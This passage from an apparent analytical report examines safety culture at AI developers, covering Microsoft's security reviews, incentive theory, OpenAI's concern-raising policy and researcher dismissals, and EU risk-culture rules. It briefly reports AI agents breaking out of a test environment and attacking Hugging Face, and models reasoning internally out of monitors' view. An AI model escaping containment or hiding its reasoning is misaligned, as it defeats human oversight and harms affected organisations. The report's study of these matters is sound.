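The optional sessions reach fewer people but may teach them more. Seven sessions on responsible AI drew 6,798 attendees in 2024, an average of about 970 each. A different programme has held more than 45 sessions since January 2026 for just over 4,000 attendees, an average of fewer than 90 each, which is still large for a discussion but small enough for people to ask questions. More than 3,000 engineers also attended workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, in which a team works out in advance how an agent might misuse a tool or exceed its permissions. These workshops are closer to the kind of practice that did well in the meta-analyses of ethics courses, because engineers can apply what they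 learn directly to the system they are building.

A summary page for Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives a larger figure of nearly 20,000 people trained, but this includes policymakers and customers. Microsoft reports that the net satisfaction score for its security courses rose from 144 in fiscal 2023 to 170, and the relevance score from 144 to 169. Like Google's course ratings, these scores measure only what people thought of the training.

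### Has security improved?

Microsoft's progress reports on its security overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, contain better evidence than its course ratings. In April 2025 the company reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on another 11. It also reported that 92% of employees' everyday work accounts used a phishing-resistant login method. This is a real improvement in the company's defenses, but it doesn't require employees to care about security, since an administrator can switch off the old login method for everyone.

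Three months later, hackers attacked organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on their own servers. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. The victims reportedly included the US agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. Much of SharePoint's code is far older than the security priority, so the flaw itself is weak evidence about whether the new reviews work. The repair is better evidence, because it came almost a year after Hogan's memo. The patches Microsoft issued earlier that July were incomplete, and it had to issue emergency ones while attacks were under way.

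One incomplete patch doesn't prove that the policy failed. Microsoft fixes many hundreds of flaws a year, and nobody outside the company knows how many fixes would have been inadequate under the old performance reviews. A year with few serious breaches wouldn't prove that the policy worked, because the number of breaches depends heavily on what attackers choose to attempt. The number of reported problems is also ambiguous. Microsoft's security response centre processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and an increase could mean worse software or more people looking for faults.

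Even with better records, the effect of reviews would be hard to isolate because Microsoft changed so much at once. In 2024 it also placed deputy security chiefs in its product groups and organised teams from its main products into "engineering waves" to overhaul security. It made security a priority in every employee's review that same year, which was understandable after two humiliating breaches but left no comparison group.

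Staffing decisions provide a little evidence of what a company values in practice. When Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in late 2026, it excluded security staff, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Rediff. This may suggest that Microsoft does not see security as mere overhead, but it also excluded marketing staff, so it may only have had fewer people to spare in those departments.

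### Jobs with several tasks

Putting a value into a performance review can backfire if the review measures some parts of a job much better than others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employee divides her attention between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure only poorly, a bonus for one task makes her work harder at it but draws her attention away from the others. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking.

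In the simplest version, the employee cares about her total effort but not how she divides it. If an hour on features earns her more than an hour on testing, she will spend every hour on features. To get both, the employer has to pay the same for one more hour of either. An employer that can't measure careful testing at all can't reward it, and may do better to drop the bonus for features and pay a flat salary. A flat salary works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which Holmström and Milgrom assume and which seems true of most engineers.

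Suppose an engineer has time before her review to either add an extra feature or complete a safety check. She is certain to earn 10 points for the feature. She loses 30 points for skipping the check only if somebody notices.

| Chance that somebody notices | Expected cost of skipping | Net gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 6 points | 4 points |
| One in three | 10 points | 0 points |
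| One in two | 15 points | −5 points |

Skipping the check benefits her on average when the chance of a penalty is one in five, even though the penalty is three times the reward, but not when the chance is one in two. Her company might believe that it values safety three times as much as features, because its review form uses that ratio, and still be rewarding her for skipping the check.

The company could raise the penalty to 60 points. With a one in five chance of discovery, the expected penalty would then be 12 points, enough to deter her. But a heavier penalty also gives her more reason to hide what she did. If she leaves the check out of her notes and so cuts the chance of discovery to one in ten, the expected penalty falls back to 6 points and she again gains by skipping the check. It may be better to reduce the reward for the feature to 5 points, which is less than the original expected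 penalty of 6 and doesn't require the company to watch her more closely.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to some employees and hard-to-measure tasks to others. An AI company could therefore give safety checks to a separate team that gets no bonus for launches. But product engineers may then treat safety as that team's problem, as Google's engineers might after its ethics work moved to the compliance office.

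Microsoft's reviews now have a competing demand of this kind. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran the company's developer division, had told managers to consider employees' use of AI tools when assessing their performance. Software can count how often an engineer uses such a tool, but it can't measure how carefully she thought about attackers. If her review covers both, the theory predicts that she will give more attention to using the tools, regardless of which one Nadella ranked higher in his memo.

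The prediction assumes that people respond mainly to rewards. Engineers also take pride in their work, and many would finish the check even if it earned them no points. Reviews may matter most for those who are undecided, or who are tired and behind schedule. The theory is still a good reason to examine which behavior a review rewards as well as which values it lists.

### Safety bonuses and unreported injuries

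Factories and building sites have used safety bonuses for decades, often by rewarding a team if it reports no injuries for a set period. A worker who cuts his hand can then cost his colleagues their bonus by going to the nurse, so the bonus rewards teams for hiding injuries as well as for preventing them.

*Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed industrial workers and compared their answers with official reports. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but about 30% had lost work time or needed restricted duties because of one. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. The paper concluded that the company's safety incentives had an indirect but significant negative influence on reporting. It was a case study without a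 comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the under-reporting the incentives caused.

The wider evidence is thin. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal policy for Congress, found only two studies that had examined whether incentive programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found a relationship. The experts it consulted nevertheless thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries. About 22% of American manufacturers had such a scheme. These bonuses can suppress reports, but the evidence does not show that they usually do.

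Executаives' safety bonuses can also fail because they reward the wrong measure. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and 11 people died. Transocean called it the best year for safety in its history because its statistics on the rate and potential severity of incidents had improved. The executives donated the money after a public outcry. Those statistics covered mostly minor accidents, which had very little to do with the risk of a catastrophe. An AI company could make the same mistake by paying bonuses for fewer offensive chatbot replies.

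For AI developers, the equivalent of an unreported injury is a suspicious test result that an engineer reruns until it disappears, or an agent that leaves its test environment for a minute and does no damage. A company needs to hear about both. Microsoft's review priority is less likely to suppress these reports than a bonus for low injury counts, because employees describe what they contributed and Hogan told them in her memo to "speak up". An engineer could list a flaw she reported as an achievement. She may hesitate if the flaw was in her own work, and often no one else knows about such flaws.

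A company can reduce this hesitation by rewarding people who report problems, whoever caused them, and penalizing only those who hide them. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to include concerns about AI, so employees can raise them without going through a manager whose bonus depends on a launch.

### Reviews and bonuses at other AI developers

Very little is public about safety criteria in reviews or bonuses at the other leading developers in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a rule like Microsoft's for ordinary staff. Hao reported in 2020 that OpenAI tied pay to its Charter, but the company does not seem to have said whether it still does. Any of these companies may consider safety in reviews without announcing it. Microsoft published Nadella's memo only after it attracted attention, and Hogan's memo became public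 through the press.

Anthropic may soon disclose more about how it pays its executives. It has been a listed American company since November 2026, and such companies must explain to shareholders how they set their top executives' pay. Its first full account should show whether any of that pay depends on safety and, if so, whether executives could improve the safety measure by reporting fewer problems.

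## Raising safety concerns at OpenAI: written policy and practice

A company that teaches its staff to care about safety should expect some of them to object to its decisions. OpenAI has a written policy on how employees can raise such objections, and it promises not to punish them for doing so. Employees tested that promise several times in 2026.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, so a researcher might have had to give up her shares to explain publicly why she left. The agreement also barred those who signed it from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the governance of advanced AI, refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

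Such agreements also affect the people who stay. The study of American investment advisers found that departures can predict scandals, but colleagues learn much less from a resignation if the person leaving can't explain it.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Within days the company told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, but it did so only after a journalist had published the terms.

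The following month, a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports their complaint that the company had used "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet. The group asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to protect people who went public after those routes had failed.

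### The Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) says it introduced an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. On 12 January 2026, it published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society" (OpenAI, 2026). The policy's examples include weak monitoring, gaps in testing before a launch, and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks from its models.

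OpenAI handles these concerns differently from reports of misconduct:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | A possible harm from OpenAI's technology, whether or not anyone has broken a rule |
| Where to raise it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
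| What happens next | Investigators collect documents and interview people | Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information |
| Timetable | Acknowledgement within about two business days, and normally an update within 30 days | None given |
| Possible result | Discipline | Compliance accepts the decision, or passes the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

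An engineer who reports a colleague for deliberately skipping a test that OpenAI's rules require can expect an investigation. If the rules don't require the test and she thinks they should, Compliance may answer that the appropriate people have already considered the matter. This lighter procedure is reasonable because safety decisions often depend on judgement, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule a release because one engineer disagrees. But confirming that the right people made a decision is much easier than confirming that they made a good one, and those people may be the managers she disagrees with.

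OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most arguments at work, but it is less reassuring when the decision is about a launch, because well-meaning people can debate a risk thoroughly and still get it wrong.

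The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolating someone. An employee is protected if she reasonably believes there is a problem, even if she turns out to be mistaken, but not if she knowingly makes a false report. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. A company has to be able to criticise poor work by someone who has raised a concern, but a resentful manager could give her a low rating and call it honest feedback, and she would have to prove his motive.

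Employees may also report concerns to public authorities, including regulators, Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling OpenAI first. The policy does not protect conversations with journalists or outside safety researchers, although European Union law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. Staff therefore have part of what the 2024 letter requested. They can go to regulators, and Compliance may take their concern to a board committee, but they have no protected route to an independent expert organisation.

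OpenAI still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and use of unapproved communication channels, both of which became important in the autumn.

### Warnings about testing

Months before the summer of 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. In the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported the executives' reply that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

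In July OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The Times saw the emails, which makes this stronger evidence than a later recollection. The two employees reached the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence, because telling senior executives that their schedule is unsafe can harm a career. As with the Challenger engineers, their warning failed because people with more authority wanted to keep to a date. The two employees warned about the right subject, but it has not been proved that the monitoring they asked for would have prevented the July attack, since it might have detected the agents too late or missed them.

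Their emails also show a limit of the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI encourages staff to start with ordinary discussion, and these employees did so with the people who could have changed the tests. A further report to Compliance might have reached the Safety and Security Committee, but only if Compliance chose to escalate a question that top executives had already answered.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took every security concern seriously, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving its practices. Other employees described months of questions that managers had brushed aside or acted on too slowly.

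Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security problems with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers stress-test models. OpenAI says it now conducts such reviews, and one source said the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

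Leaders' reactions to outsiders may also have taught staff what to expect if they raised concerns. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Frenkel and colleagues report that the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, replied in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500, but an employee who saw his first message might still have hesitated to report a flaw.

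OpenAI did act on employees' concerns in late September, when it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Withholding a new flagship model is expensive, so this is good evidence that staff can influence a major decision. But by then the company had suffered a public disaster and paused training of its most advanced models, whereas the two employees who wrote their emails months earlier could offer only a prediction.

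### The preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risks to senior staff in other teams.

OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), adding that research leaders for each subject report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing Constantin's article, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle individual risks, but they disagree about whether what remains amounts to a team.

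The arrangement has advantages, because a biologist who works with the researchers building a model may learn about a problem sooner. But some dangers involve more than one subject. If an agent is good at both hacking and AI research, someone who considers the two abilities together could be more worried than two specialists who each consider one. Jain could combine the specialists' findings if she hears about them in time.

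The reorganisation also coincided with several departures. Safety leader Johannes Heidecke, ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and Joshua Achiam had all recently left, according to the Financial Times report cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Achiam had led the mission alignment team, which OpenAI broke up earlier in the year. Employees with concerns about the mission or severe risks could no longer take them to the people responsible for those subjects in January.

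### The October dismissals

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

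The three had been trying to preserve researchers' ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model plans something harmful, the plan may appear there. New designs could let models do more of this reasoning internally, where people can't read it. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs.

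On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts that OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted for its investigation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three also deny being its source, and OpenAI's public case against them is about mishandling information in general.

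| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Repeated violations of "clear policies" on sensitive information | A pretext, with no reasons in writing and few details |
| Contact with outside evaluators | Only part of the mishandling | Part of their jobs, within the norms of the time |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
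| An executive's email | No problem with Wang's access itself | Wang had asked IT to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
| Effect on colleagues | The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Colleagues are afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders |

Part of OpenAI's case is supported by its written policy, which had listed unapproved communication channels as misconduct nine months earlier. The company also had good reason to worry about protecting its secrets. Later in October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Some of the employees who spoke to Reuters had themselves wanted tighter control of information for years.

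Korbak, Wang and Balesni have a strong case that the rules were unclear. Their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, states that the METR investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Korbak's job was to talk to METR. Balesni told the Journal that he had removed company secrets from his proposal and received authorisation before discussing it with Greenblatt. If their managers knew about these conversations and allowed them, dismissal was a harsh way to make clear that the rules were stricter than people had thought.

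The researchers' use of disappearing messages makes the dispute harder to settle, because neither they nor OpenAI can produce the deleted messages to show what, if anything, the researchers disclosed. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Confidentiality may prevent OpenAI from publishing some of the evidence, but the company could presumably describe the alleged violations to the three people accused of them.

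It would help to know how OpenAI treated others who did the same things. The Journal reports that security staff also questioned other employees. If many of them had used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the dismissals would look selective, as Google's enforcement of its rule on reviewing papers did to Timnit Gebru's colleagues. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it dismissed everyone who had used Signal this way, or if these three had shared much more sensitive material.

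An earlier case was similar. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and shared it with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He later said the company had accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers, and had also told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to it. Employees who remember this case are likely to interpret the later one in light of it, though two disputed cases don't establish a policy of punishing critics.

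Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage colleagues from raising concerns. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in unvested shares and thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal. Her expected loss is $20,000, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If she doesn't know which subjects are permitted, she has reason to avoid even those that are. Telling her that the company welcomes concerns will not help much unless it also lowers her estimate of the risk.

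The evidence that this has happened is still weak. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid, but he is a party to the dispute. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. An anonymous staff survey would be more informative than either account, particularly if OpenAI had also run one before October.

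### What staff may tell an evaluator

The three researchers wanted OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic did something similar in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. According to the Journal, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

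This rule is easier to follow than a general instruction to handle sensitive information carefully, because it makes sharing the default and names the exceptions. An Anthropic engineer who wants to show METR the records of an agent's misconduct can check whether they fall under an exception. If they don't and a manager objects, she can cite the company's instruction.

The exception for architectures covers the subject that most worried OpenAI's dismissed researchers. Evaluators may notice from a model's outputs that its written reasoning has become less informative, but they would probably learn this earlier if staff could tell them that the company was designing a model to reason internally. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs from competitors, but it could perhaps protect them and still inform evaluators by letting one or two METR researchers see architectural plans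 under stricter conditions.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access. In October the company announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, assessed its safety systems from within. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. The pilot is evidence against that, but it doesn't show how much evaluators will see or whether employees will speak freely to them.

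### Where the values came from

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among them. Signing such a letter publicly is riskier than answering an anonymous survey, although it becomes safer as more colleagues sign.

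We can't tell from this number what most staff think. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, the 394 signers would be about 8% of them, and some of the others may have agreed without signing. The letter also asked for a coordinated slowdown, so supporting it did not require anyone to let a competitor get ahead. An employee could sign sincerely and still want OpenAI to launch its next model on time as long as its rivals were launching theirs.

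If the count is right, more than 600 signatures came from other companies, and OpenAI's Charter and reporting policy can't explain those. The attack, a shared professional culture and years of public argument about AI risk could explain signatures at all the companies. To identify any effect of OpenAI's tools, a researcher would need to know which teams the OpenAI signatories worked in, when they joined, and what they thought before joining.

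The careers of the three dismissed researchers suggest that OpenAI hired people who already held safety values. Korbak had studied how to align language models and worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Before joining OpenAI, they had also started working with researchers from several companies on a paper about preserving readable chains of thought. Wang's case is less clear because she had been an intern at OpenAI in 2019, when she helped write a report on trustworthy AI development, and that experience may have shaped her views.

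OpenAI's mission may still have affected how they acted on those values. They wrote that the mission had been central to their lives, and urged former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. The company also gave them relevant jobs and, at least for a time, permission to work with outsiders. Researchers who care about safety can do much more about it with access to the models.

Leaders can weaken that support without changing any policy. When employees raised concerns about OpenAI's Pentagon contracts in early 2026, Altman told them that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* takes the quotation from a New Yorker profile and also reports his remark that his "vibes" don't fit much traditional AI safety work. Altman can reasonably say that employees should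 not decide which wars to support, but they may conclude that he isn't interested in their opinion, even if the written policy invites it.

David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, resigned in October after more than three years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge. The executives' reply to the two employees who warned about monitoring fits that description. Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

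Others have stayed and kept objecting. According to Mint, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in November on disagreements inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause training, and several workers doubted that management took safety seriously. The report is evidence that the October dismissals did not silence everyone. However, employees who trust a company's internal channels have less need to speak anonymously to journalists, and OpenAI's policy gives little protection to those who do.

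OpenAI has also had to replace safety staff it lost earlier. Jan Leike and several colleagues resigned in 2024. In August of that year, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained (Fortune, 2024). Korbak, Balesni and Wang were among the safety researchers who joined afterwards, and they have now left too. If OpenAI depends on people who bring their safety values with them, its next recruits will want to know why these three had to leave, and the company has not yet given a specific public explanation.

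## Safety culture as a regulatory requirement and how it is measured

A code of practice from European regulators, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, lists good results in an anonymous staff survey among its suggested signs of a healthy risk culture. Other industries have run similar surveys for decades, and researchers have compared their results with accident records.

### The European measure on risk culture

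The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a major cyberattack or the loss of control over a model. Article 55, which lists these duties, doesn't mention culture. The commitment to a healthy risk culture comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests a reason for including risk culture: leaders' commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice.

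The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The drafters gave seven example indicators, with "and/or" before the last, so a company doesn't have to satisfy them all:

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff. Amodei's fortnightly talks at Anthropic might count, but so might a single email that few people read.
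2. Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring did so, and executives replied. A company could satisfy this indicator without ever changing a decision.
3. Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. An evaluator whose bonus depends on the launch date would be a clear failure. A badly designed safety bonus could also fail, by discouraging people from reporting problems.
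4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the safety framework. Running a survey is not enough, because the results have to be good.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports. A low number of reports is ambiguous, since it could mean few problems or frightened employees.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find. OpenAI has done the second part by publishing its Raising Concerns Policy.
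7. Nobody retaliates against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that she reasonably believes to be true. Retaliation includes negative evaluations as well as dismissal. The protection is for disclosures to authorities, so it would not obviously cover a researcher who talked to METR.

The fifth and seventh indicators concern conduct, so they could provide evidence on the fourth rung of the ladder. A company could meet most of the sixth indicator by sending an automated yearly email.

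Companies have much clearer instructions on who is responsible for risk than on risk culture. Under Measure 8.1, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development, which an inspector could check from an organisation chart. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for that measure but only a set of priorities for risk culture. Measure 8.2 requires adequate resources for the people who manage risk, including computing power, which Jan Leike said his team at OpenAI had struggled to get.

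### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28, many of them small firms unlikely to have models with systemic risk. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. xAI signed only that chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and Meta declined to sign.

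Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents from model providers, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, as described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion.

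The Commission would struggle to fine a company for an unhealthy culture alone, because the Act itself doesn't require a healthy one. Following the Code also doesn't guarantee that a company has met its legal duties. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), companies may cite the Code to show that they comply, but only official technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance. Lawmakers have also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that did not sign it.

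To penalise a company for its culture, the Commission would have to connect that culture to a breach of the Act. For example, if engineers kept quiet about a failed test because they feared their manager, the company might not have assessed a systemic risk properly. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under codes of practice when it sets a fine, so a broken commitment about culture could affect the amount.

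The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the subjects of the safety requests as model safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, but not risk culture. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which could bring it closer to examining risk culture. But the Code's rules for incident reports focus on what the model did and why, so a company could explain how its agents escaped without mentioning that employees had warned about monitoring.

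Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office cannot see important judgements, such as when a company decides to stop testing. Signatories must keep track of their "key decisions" about systemic risk and give the AI Office this information on request, but they can wait until it asks to compile it, so hindsight could affect what they report. The Office may learn more from its new Whistleblower Tool, which lets people report suspected breaches confidentially, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The chapter's chairs had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel in 2025.

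Companies have published little about how they meet the measure on risk culture. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. Signatories must publish a summary of their safety framework only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. None of the four companies appears to have published a staff survey, or the number of internal reports it received and what it did about them, as evidence of a healthy risk culture.

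### How other industries survey safety climate

Three typical statements from safety climate questionnaires, slightly reworded, are:

- Top management considers safety when setting production speed and schedules.
- My supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule.
- It is difficult to speak up if I see a problem with patient care.

The first two come from the scale Zohar and Luria used in factories. The third comes from the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, a hospital survey that Sexton and colleagues adapted from an earlier questionnaire for airline crews and published in 2006.

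Respondents usually rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the scores for negative statements, so a 2 for "it is difficult to speak up" becomes a 4. Someone who answered 4, 5 and 2 to the statements above would score 4, 5 and 4, an average of 4.33. The hospital questionnaire converts averages to a scale from 0 to 100 by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25, so 4.33 becomes 83. Hospitals often report the share of staff who score at least 75.

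Researchers also check whether members of a team agree before they treat their average answer as the team's climate. If five people answer 5 and five answer 1, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had answered 3. But the divided team has no shared perception, and its manager may be treating some people much worse than others.

Reader and colleagues surveyed more than 7,000 European pilots for a 2016 study and found that those on insecure contracts, such as agency work, rated safety culture lower. An airline that surveyed only its permanent staff could have missed this. Nuclear operators often combine questionnaires with interviews and observation, because people may describe a habit as normal once they have stopped noticing it. In a 2014 study of 63 American nuclear sites, Morrow, Koves and Barnes found that sites with better survey results tended to have better safety performance in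 the same year, though the link with later performance was less consistent.

### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

Several meta-analyses have found that workplaces with better safety climate scores have fewer accidents.

| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke (2006) | Safety climate and accidents | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues (2009) | A work group's shared climate and its accidents or injuries | −0.39 |
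| Beus and colleagues (2010) | An organisation's climate and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | Injuries and an organisation's later climate | −0.29 |

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, which is about 5% for −0.22 and 15% for −0.39. Climate scores are therefore useful for comparing many workplaces, but they are weak predictors of whether a particular one will have an accident next year.

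The last two rows of the table show that safety climate and accidents can affect each other. A worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger has good reason to rate her employer's safety lower. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later climate scores slightly better than scores predicted later injuries. If researchers survey staff in December and compare their answers with the past year's accidents, they may mostly be measuring how staff reacted to those accidents.

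Clarke found a more consistent link in studies that measured climate first and accidents afterwards. This suggests that climate affects accidents but doesn't prove it, because a factory with dangerous machines may have had accidents before the survey and continued to have them afterwards. Under-reporting can also distort the results. Probst and colleagues (2008) found that construction companies with poor climates left more injuries unreported, which can make them look safer than they are in official figures.

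Zohar (2002) provides better evidence of cause because it was an experiment, in which supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. These conversations became more frequent, but not in the comparison groups. Minor injuries also fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores rose. Changing what supervisors did apparently improved both the climate and workers' conduct. AI companies could try something similar by asking engineers each week whether their manager had discussed a test result or only the launch date, then giving managers the answers.

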